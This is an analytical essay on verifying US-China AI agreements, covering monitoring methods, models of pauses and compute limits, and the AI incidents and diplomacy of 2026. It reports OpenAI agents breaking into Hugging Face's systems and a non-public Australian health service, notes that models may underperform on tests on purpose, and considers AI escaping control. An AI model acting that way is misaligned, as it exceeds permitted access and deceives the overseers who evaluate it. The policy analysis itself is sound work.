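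In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that governments could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could do so five years after starting a serious effort. They reached this view even though they assumed that algorithms would improve rapidly and that developers could spread training over many small sites. In April 2026, Harack was still describing what new tools "could" do (Harack 2026, in *AI Verification*).

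### Checking declared training runs

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how monitors can check a company's record of a declared training run by repeating a small part of the calculation and seeing whether they get the same result. If the company divides its record into 1,000 segments and falsifies 50, monitors who rerun 60 at random have a 96 per cent chance of picking at least one false segment. This takes 6 per cent of the original computing. Monitors would have to do it inside something like the neutral data centre to keep the model secret.

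Rerunning a declared computation can show that the declaration is true but not that it is complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore proposes accounting for all large-scale computing, so that monitors would ask about any chip with no declared use over some period. Monitors could also classify a machine's work from general measurements, such as its power use and network traffic, without seeing the data. Distributed training weakens this approach because, if developers can combine many small clusters into one large run, monitors can't safely ignore the small ones.

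### Intelligence and whistleblowers

Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers are the main protection against undeclared sites. Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme from inspectors for years, until Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. A secret AI project also needs engineers, electricity and equipment, any of which can expose it. But smaller projects have fewer people who might talk, and a lack of reports doesn't prove that no project exists.

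Harack and colleagues think that governments could set up programmes of interviews and protection for whistleblowers fairly quickly, but they would not rest an agreement on these alone. The table compares the main methods as they stand in late 2026:

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | How much computing a country could do | What the chips are doing | Partial tracing exists; full tracking needs access to factories |
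| Satellites and power records | Most open sites above 10 megawatts | Small or well-hidden sites | Exists |
| Inspecting data centres | Number of chips, connections, whether they are off | What the machines compute | Possible now with the owner's consent |
| Reporting from hardware | Whether computing followed the rules | Anything on unmonitored machines | Partly available in leading chips; the full system does not exist |
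| Rerunning declared training | Whether a declaration is true | Undeclared runs | Known method, untried between rival states |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Hidden sites and intentions, sometimes | That nothing is hidden | Exists |

Together, these methods could make it hard to cheat on a very large scale at a known site. Hidden chips are the main gap, because monitors who cannot find them see only what each government chooses to show.

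### Better monitoring and better spying

Even narrow reports can reveal something if the recipient collects enough of them. Daley gives the example of repeated statements that a data centre has complied with the rules. Combined with satellite images, power records and job advertisements, they might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments and when it will finish its next model. A government also has to consider what its rival could learn from the same data in five years, with better AI.

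Daley expects this to produce a feedback loop in which governments share less data because they fear spying, doubt about compliance grows, and opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand closer monitoring. Technical progress can make the loop worse, because tools that find hidden training runs also extract secrets from honest reports. Daley therefore wants every monitoring channel tested for what it leaks, both when it is queried repeatedly and when its data is combined with other sources. It is still a conjecture that any system could withstand a determined state.

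No measurement can settle how much doubt is acceptable. In the nuclear test ban debate, opponents pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This method worked, but supporters could reply that digging one was difficult and likely to attract attention. Opponents of an AI agreement will be able to make a similar argument about small clusters and distributed training.

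### A pause that becomes harder to police

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows why the monitoring needs described so far would grow during a pause. In its model, a leading country and a follower six months behind both stop improving their AI but keep adding compute, which doubles every six months. The gap between their AI stays the same, but a secret programme that the follower launches later in the pause has more compute, so it passes the leader sooner. It would need 12 months if launched at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months if launched two years in.

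This catch-up time is also how long the leader has to discover the programme and respond. If monitoring would produce an average of m findings of cheating a month, the chance of at least one finding within w months is 1 − exp(−mw).

Gan gives complying a value of 2.5 and racing a value of 1. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival finds out too late, but 1 if its rival finds out in time and restarts its own programme. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery in time reaches 32 per cent, which requires m to be at least 0.383/w. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 × m, and neither will accept a reduction greater than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so m can't exceed 0.056. Both limits can be met only if w is at least 6.89 months.

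| Months into the pause | Time to discover and respond (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Worth paying for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, although neither country has cheated or narrowed the gap. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last until month 31.8. If it cost twice as much, the countries would not enter the agreement. If they also agreed to do equal amounts of safety research and could verify it, the pause would last until month 25.5, because cooperation would be safer and so worth more.

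Closely matched rivals have less time before the follower catches up. If the follower had as much compute as the leader and were six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months even at the start. At the basic cost of monitoring, two such rivals could never begin a pause. The American lead in compute therefore makes a pause easier to police, but that lead shrinks as China builds its own chips.

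Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. The model treats being overtaken during the pause as a serious loss, though in the example the original leader would still reach the final milestone first. A 32 per cent chance of discovery is enough to deter a country that calculates as the model assumes, but a country that cheated anyway would go undetected 68 per cent of the time, so a government that feared even a single breach would want much closer monitoring.

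Gan counts the money spent on monitoring but not the secrets it reveals. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the minimum monitoring needed to verify a pause rises every month, while the maximum a state can accept without endangering its security stays the same. A pause could therefore fail on security grounds well before it became too expensive. In Gan's model, the minimum rises only because compute keeps growing, so a pause that also froze the number of chips would stop the rise. This is a strong reason to count chips even if nobody can see what they are doing.

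### The erosion of compute limits

A fixed limit on the size of training runs becomes less effective over time, because better algorithms get the same ability from less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated the improvement at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match a run of 10²⁶ operations with about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years.

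To see what this does to monitoring, suppose that a run lasts 100 days and that each H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40 per cent of its maximum. At about a kilowatt per chip, the same ability then requires:

| Years later | Operations | H100 chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 29 megawatts |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,800 | 5 megawatts |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 | 0.8 megawatts |
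| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 130 | 0.13 megawatts |

After about seven months, the project's power use falls below the 10 megawatts that satellites can reliably spot. By the third year, the project is close to the size of a shipping container. To keep covering the same ability, an agreement would have to lower its limit by about 14 per cent every month, and each reduction would bring more universities and ordinary businesses under the rules.

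Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals with an outright ban above some level. One sets the limit at 10²⁴ operations, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer could reproduce today's 10²⁶-operation run within the 10²⁵ limit in 15 months and within the 10²⁴ limit in 31.

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. A duty to declare training runs above 10²⁶ would not have covered these models, nor would a ban on runs above 10²⁷, though lower thresholds might have. Kaplan added that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had usually been too high, which suggests that outsiders cannot reliably tell whether a model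 exceeds a limit.

Compute limits still have some value. The sixfold figure applies to reaching an existing level of ability, and a rival with the same algorithms and more chips can still go further. An agreement to stop either side from pulling far ahead could therefore work for longer than one to stop anyone from building a particular dangerous system. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If experiments need many chips, a limit on the total number would also slow the discovery of better algorithms.

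Governments could instead limit what a model can do, as measured by tests. This avoids the problem of efficiency, but it requires access to the model itself, one of a laboratory's most valuable secrets. A model might also underperform on purpose, or become more capable after the test. Daley notes that some models gain abilities when they use more computing power on each answer, without any new training run to declare.

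### Agreements that need little checking

Coe and Vaynman's transparency condition also explains why rivals can sometimes agree with little or no inspection when cheating would gain them little. In the earlier example, successful cheating raised a state's payoff from 40 to 70, and monitors needed a 17 per cent chance of catching each attempt. If successful cheating raised the payoff only to 50, the expected gain would be 0.5 and the expected loss at least 1, even with no monitoring.

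Governments that pool money or computing for a shared purpose can check compliance by seeing how the joint project uses those resources. Harack and colleagues think governments could verify such projects today. Governments could also share knowledge about the risks of AI, as long as the sender could tolerate that knowledge being misused.

Notification would be a slightly larger commitment. As Daley suggests, Washington and Beijing could promise to tell each other before starting a very large training run, without limiting what either may build. This would reduce surprise, but it would need some of the checks described above. It would also become less effective as compute limits erode, unless the threshold for notification fell. A country that expected a decisive lead would have reason to refuse.

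A promise to report accidents, as in the incident channel agreed in September 2026, is simpler because neither government has to open its data centres. But an AI system that escapes control inside a company's own network may leave no trace abroad, unlike the Chernobyl accident, whose radiation reached Swedish instruments whatever Moscow said. Reporting can also be risky, since warning a rival about a dangerous weakness reveals that the weakness exists. The channel will therefore be most reliable for accidents that both sides can see or that threaten both.

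Rules of conduct govern what a state does with its AI rather than what it owns. A ban on using AI agents against hospitals or nuclear command systems would need no inspectors, because the victim would see the damage. But the victim would not always know who was responsible, and could respond only afterwards. A promise to keep humans in charge of weapons is harder to check, because an outsider cannot tell from a missile's flight whether a person or an AI decided to launch it. Harack and colleagues expect verification of rules for AI weapons to remain limited even after five years of work.

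Governments can also test monitoring methods together before they agree on any limits. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and negotiators later used its work in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. American and Chinese engineers could begin with a data centre that contains no secrets and try to fool each other's monitoring instruments.

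## The AI incidents of 2026 and the talks that followed

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on the dangers of AI before the incidents of 2026. Biden and Xi agreed to the talks at their summit in California in November 2023, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement.

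On 16 November 2024, at a summit in Lima, the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government included this in its own account of the meeting. Neither had announced any plan to let a machine make that decision, so neither gave anything up, and the statement included no means of verification. Still, the two governments had agreed on something about military AI without an accident prompting them to do so.

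### A ship in the Middle East and two break-ins

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces received a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. They began planning a response and came close to intercepting the ship. On 18 September, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the military had used AI in preparing the report.

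People have made the same kind of mistake without AI. In 1993 American intelligence wrongly reported that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy shadowed it for weeks, until inspectors in Saudi Arabia searched the cargo and found none. Washington refused to apologise, which Beijing resented. An interception in 2026 would probably have caused similar anger, but during a war and when China's navy was much stronger. AI may make such errors more common, because a model can quickly turn weak evidence into a fluent report.

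The other incidents involved OpenAI's agents, models that carry out computer tasks on their own. Agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, whose website developers use to share AI models. In June 2026 an OpenAI model also entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. This happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

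In the Middle East, people nearly acted on a false report that AI had helped write. In the OpenAI cases, the AI itself did something that a victim could easily take for espionage. Either kind of incident could start a dispute between Washington and Beijing, but they call for different precautions. Better checks on intelligence could catch a false report, while keeping an agent out of a foreign network would take better containment.

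### The agreements of May and September

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Researchers judged the outcome differently. Those at Fudan University in Shanghai thought the summit had helped put AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks (Fudan University, 2026). Specialists writing for DigiChina, a Stanford University forum, saw only "uncertain promise" in the newly announced channels (*What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*).

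The first session took place on 20 September in New York, where Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, were negotiating over trade. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gives AI one sentence at the end. China's Commerce Ministry later described the session as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Diplomats and national security officials had led the Geneva talks. Trade negotiators meet often and can link AI to other things that each side wants, but Bessent and He do not command the analysts and naval officers who nearly stopped the Chinese ship.

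Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the morning of the 24th, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also" (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). This plainly overstated how far the two agreed. Xi later said at the White House that the two countries had a responsibility to keep the development of AI "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

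They still produced an agreement. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, quotes the White House's account of it, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese one:

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
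| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | By November | In November 2026 |
| Direct line | Channel for "SI incidents" | Channel for "AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | Both sides agreed on "super intelligence" | No mention of such an agreement |

The difference in wording could affect what the channel covers. Taken literally, an "SI incident" would involve superintelligence, so an ordinary AI agent that broke into a network would not count. The White House uses "SI" for AI in general, so the two governments probably mean the same thing. If they don't, they may not find out until one of them expects a warning and does not get it.

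None of the eight Chinese points mentions military AI. A closing paragraph says that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

### What became of the promises

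Bessent described the plans on 10 November at a dinner in New York. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), he said the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep humans in charge of them. China's public summary listed neither subject. A week later, the governments had not announced a date for the November exchange.

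Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for more coordination against the risks of AI, but it mentions neither the dialogue nor the channel. On 23 November Brookings, a Washington think tank, was still offering an online discussion of how the governments were taking both forward (*What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026)). It is unclear whether officials held the promised exchange by the end of November.

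The channel seems to have been unfinished too. In his November speech, Bessent spoke of it as still being set up, and public statements did not specify who would staff it. The 1963 hotline opened ten weeks after the agreement to create it, and by early December ten weeks had passed since the agreement on the incident channel. The new channel's technology should be much simpler, since the two governments already have secure telephone links. They have more work to do in deciding who may call, about what, and who must answer.

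Trump told the American network NBC that in Shenzhen he and Xi had both favoured at least "minimum guardrails" for super intelligence but had not discussed what the minimum was, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Without a defined minimum, neither government can keep or break the promise, so it adds little to the September agreement. It does show that Trump was willing to use the word "guardrails", which he had rejected two months earlier.

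Bessent made a more definite claim, that the two presidents had agreed that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI. Beijing's account of the Shenzhen meeting does not confirm this and mentions only Xi's remarks about human control over AI in general. Xi may well have agreed, since the idea is consistent with his public remarks and his joint statement with Biden on nuclear weapons. But both governments published the nuclear commitment in 2024, while the 2026 understanding was described by one American official and Chinese commanders have no published text to follow.

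The understanding would be weak even if both sides confirmed it, because an officer who approves a machine-generated list of targets, or who has only a few seconds to object, still takes part in the decision. Human participation also did not stop the false report about the Chinese ship from reaching American forces, who took it seriously.

### What would set off an alert

Bessent wants each government to warn the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models. As Berkowitz pointed out in September, nobody has explained which incidents are serious enough or what a warning should contain. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries also lack a common understanding of how to respond, so a technical failure could look like an attack.

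The incidents of 2026 show how hard it will be to set a threshold for notifying the other government. The intrusion in Australia harmed neither China nor the United States, so Washington might see no reason to tell Beijing. China has an interest in Hugging Face's security because the company distributes models from Chinese as well as American developers, but a government might still regard a break-in there as a private matter for the company. The false report about the ship concerned China directly, but American officers who believed it would not have warned Beijing in advance. Once they knew it was false, they had good reason to keep quiet about their mistake.

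Speed is another difficulty, because a government can't pass on news of an incident until it learns of it. State laws give developers between three and 15 days to report a serious incident, and the report goes to state officials. A company may tell Washington sooner, but if it doesn't, the victim could discover the intrusion before the American government hears of it.

A simple calculation shows why that matters. Suppose that a government finds a rival's AI in one of its networks and, from the evidence alone, puts the chance of an accident at 30 per cent. It expects the rival to send a warning before the discovery in 80 per cent of accidents. It also expects a false warning, sent as cover, in 10 per cent of deliberate attacks. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives these results:

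| What the rival does before the discovery | Chance that it was an accident |
|---|---|
| Sends a warning | 77% |
| Says nothing | 9% |

A warning through the channel reassures the victim that an incident was an accident, but if no warning comes, the victim is more likely to suspect that it was deliberate. Suppose companies report to their governments so slowly that the rival can warn first in only 30 per cent of accidents. The true chance that an incident without a warning was an accident is then 25 per cent. A victim that still expects prompt warnings will put that chance at 9 per cent and may retaliate for something nobody intended. A channel could therefore make misunderstandings worse unless companies have to tell their own governments very quickly.

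Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warned that distrust could hinder them. The two governments could also send each other test alerts based on invented accidents, which would reveal disagreements about the threshold before a real accident did.

### Chip limits and Trump's rejection of global rules

On 16 November, three days before the meeting in Shenzhen, Washington announced its rule against renting advanced American computing power to Chinese companies. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump also told the summit that the United States opposed global rules that could control or suppress AI.

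An incident channel is compatible with both decisions because it limits nobody's models or chips, just as the 1963 hotline limited no missiles. But the timing was poor by the standards of Osgood's plan for small reciprocal steps, in which he warned against mixing conciliation with threats. A Chinese official who doubted American motives could point out that the United States wanted to hear about China's accidents in the same week it cut off more of China's computing power.

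Beijing cancelled nothing in response. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. The two expected to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami. China had cut several military channels in 2022 after a quarrel over Taiwan, so its willingness to keep talking in 2026 was a change. But it also had a trade truce to protect, due to expire on 10 January 2027.

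### Did the incidents cause the talks?

If the incidents caused the talks, the governments should have become more willing to talk after learning of them. The order of events fits this only in part:

| Date in 2026 | Incident or alarm | Diplomacy |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | Anthropic's Mythos model worries American officials; false report about a Chinese ship | |
| 13–15 May | | Trump and Xi agree to hold an AI dialogue |
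| June | OpenAI model enters the Australian service | |
| 18 September | CNN reveals the ship incident | |
| 20 September | | First AI dialogue, in New York |
| 23–25 September | | Agreement on regular talks and an incident channel |
| 19 November | | Meeting in Shenzhen |

The Australian intrusion cannot explain the decision to hold a dialogue, because the decision came a month before the intrusion. The ship incident might explain part of the decision, because some American officials knew about it in the spring. But it could have influenced the Chinese government only if Chinese officials knew about it too, and CNN published the story only two days before the New York talks, which left very little time to devise a channel and persuade both governments to accept it.

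The Mythos model is a better candidate. Alarm over what it could do, rather than any accident, led to the executive order on testing, which freed Bessent to explore a similar framework with China. The model also frightened the American government more clearly than the Chinese one, which had long-standing worries about American military AI.

The diplomatic calendar also explains much of why the talks happened. Trump and Xi had planned several meetings for 2026, mostly to settle disputes over tariffs and farm goods, and they needed results to announce at each one. A dialogue on AI is an easy result to announce. The maritime agreement of 1998 followed a similar recovery in relations, years after the encounter at sea that had shown the need for it. The Geneva talks and the nuclear statement of 2024 also show that the two governments could discuss AI without an incident forcing them to.

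Between May and September, the planned dialogue grew to include a direct line for incidents. The break-ins and the false report most plausibly made a difference here, since they gave negotiators concrete examples of what the line would be for. But the idea was at least two years old, since Ruhl had proposed an AI incidents hotline in 2024. Neither government cited an incident as the reason for the September agreement in its summary. Most likely, better relations made the talks possible, Mythos made Washington more interested, and the incidents helped turn one part of the agenda into a specific proposal. Records of the New York meeting could change this judgement, especially if they showed that either side had raised the ship.

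### The comparison with 1962

The ship incident closely resembles parts of the Cuban crisis. In both, American forces prepared to stop a rival's ships because of a suspected nuclear cargo, and faulty information could have led to a clash. American intelligence missed real warheads in Cuba, and in 2026 it reported nuclear parts that did not exist. The incident also resembles the U-2 flight that strayed over Siberia, because the danger came from an error far below the president.

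In a 2024 Foreign Affairs essay, *Kissinger and the True Meaning of Détente*, the historian Niall Ferguson defends détente, the policy under which Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger negotiated with the Soviet Union while continuing to compete with it. By his account, they negotiated to reduce the risk of nuclear war while the United States recovered from the Vietnam War, and did not expect friendship. Ferguson recommends a similar mixture of negotiation and competition with China, and thinks that treating détente as appeasement misreads Kissinger's aims.

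The argument has the merit of requiring very little trust, and it fits the autumn of 2026 quite well, when the two governments agreed to talk about accidents and went on fighting over chips. But détente also bought time for the Soviet Union, which kept adding warheads and invaded Afghanistan in 1979. In AI, delay would help whichever side was catching up, so Washington and Beijing would judge the same bargain differently. Ferguson himself also describes two AI races, one between companies and one between superpowers, and a détente between governments would not slow the competition between OpenAI and Anthropic.

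Others draw a narrower lesson from 1962, that rivals should set up communications before they need them. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit, argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. The emphasis on habit is sensible, given that China left American calls unanswered in 2001 and 2023. A warning that an American agent had escaped would be more useful to China than an American complaint, so Chinese officials would have a reason to answer. They took General Milley's calls in 2020 and 2021 for a similar reason.

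#### No visible catastrophe

The same events frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev at the same time, and each knew the other was frightened. Nothing comparable happened in 2026. The public heard about the ship months later, the break-ins did no obvious lasting damage, and Trump was still dismissing AI critics' warnings in September. A leader who has seen only minor accidents may even conclude that the technology is safer than he had feared.

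Xi's appeals for human control do not show that he was frightened either. He gives up little by making them, and they make Beijing look responsible beside Washington. If restraint depends on shared fear, the incidents of 2026 have not yet produced that fear. They have probably done more to improve communication, which was also the most reliable effect of earlier shocks.

#### Private companies

The US and Soviet governments owned the missiles of 1962 and could order their withdrawal. The AI agents that entered other people's systems in 2026 belonged to a company, and the US government might not learn what a company's models have done unless the company tells it. Even if Trump promises to warn Xi about accidents, he cannot guarantee that OpenAI will notice them all.

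China's open models make the problem harder. Once Moonshot has published a model's weights, someone in a third country can run it and cause an incident that neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government knows about. Moscow had a similar problem when Soviet officers shot down an American plane over Cuba without permission. But those officers were under military discipline, and Khrushchev could tighten their orders afterwards. Both governments already regulate companies to some extent, but they have much less control over people who have downloaded the weights.

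#### Faster change

In 1963 the negotiators could use a draft treaty from the previous summer, because nuclear explosions still produced the same flash and fallout. AI changes much more in a year, so a limit based on today's models could be obsolete before the two governments sign it.

This is a strong objection to copying the test ban but a weak one to copying the hotline. A duty to report that a model has entered a foreign network does not depend on the model's size or the chips that trained it. Faster change may even strengthen the case for agreements on conduct, since governments can't know which capabilities they will need to worry about next year.

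#### Accident or attack

A missile base in Cuba could only be deliberate. When Khrushchev asked about the plane over Siberia, Kennedy could explain that a pilot had got lost, and Soviet radar had tracked a single aircraft that behaved as if it were lost. But an AI agent that breaks into a network may leave the same traces as a team of government hackers. Its government can truthfully say that nobody ordered the intrusion, but a government that did order it could say the same.

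Between 11 and 17 November, the week before the Shenzhen meeting, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency and the American air traffic system, among others. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that officials and companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. Had the cause stayed unknown for longer, or had the outages come during a confrontation over Taiwan, some in Washington would surely have suspected China. Such uncertainty about the cause of an incident makes a direct line more valuable than it would have been in 1962, but it also makes messages sent over that line harder to believe.

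### What AI might have done in earlier crises

Michael O'Hanlon, a defence specialist at Brookings, asked in *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* (2025) what might have happened if AI had made the decisions in three Cold War crises. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, many of Kennedy's advisers at first favoured air strikes, and a system trained on the military thinking of the time might have recommended them too. In September 1983, sunlight reflected from clouds caused a Soviet satellite system to report five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve many more and treated the warning as false. O'Hanlon's third case is Able Archer, a NATO exercise held the same autumn.

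O'Hanlon uses these three cases to argue that people must keep the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Biden and Xi had agreed. He is persuasive about the size of the risk, but we cannot tell from the cases what an AI would have done. A well-designed system might have judged the satellite warning unlikely to be real for the same reason that Petrov did. People also came close to disaster without AI in 1962, and all three cases favour the human record because they ended well.

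His examples concern machines that replace human judgement. The false report of 2026 shows a more immediate danger, in which people still make the decisions but rely on a machine's output. Petrov knew his satellites were new and had reason to doubt them. An officer who reads a well-written intelligence report may not know that AI helped produce it, or which of its claims rest on a checked source. American commanders could protect themselves by ordering that those claims be labelled, which would need no treaty with China.
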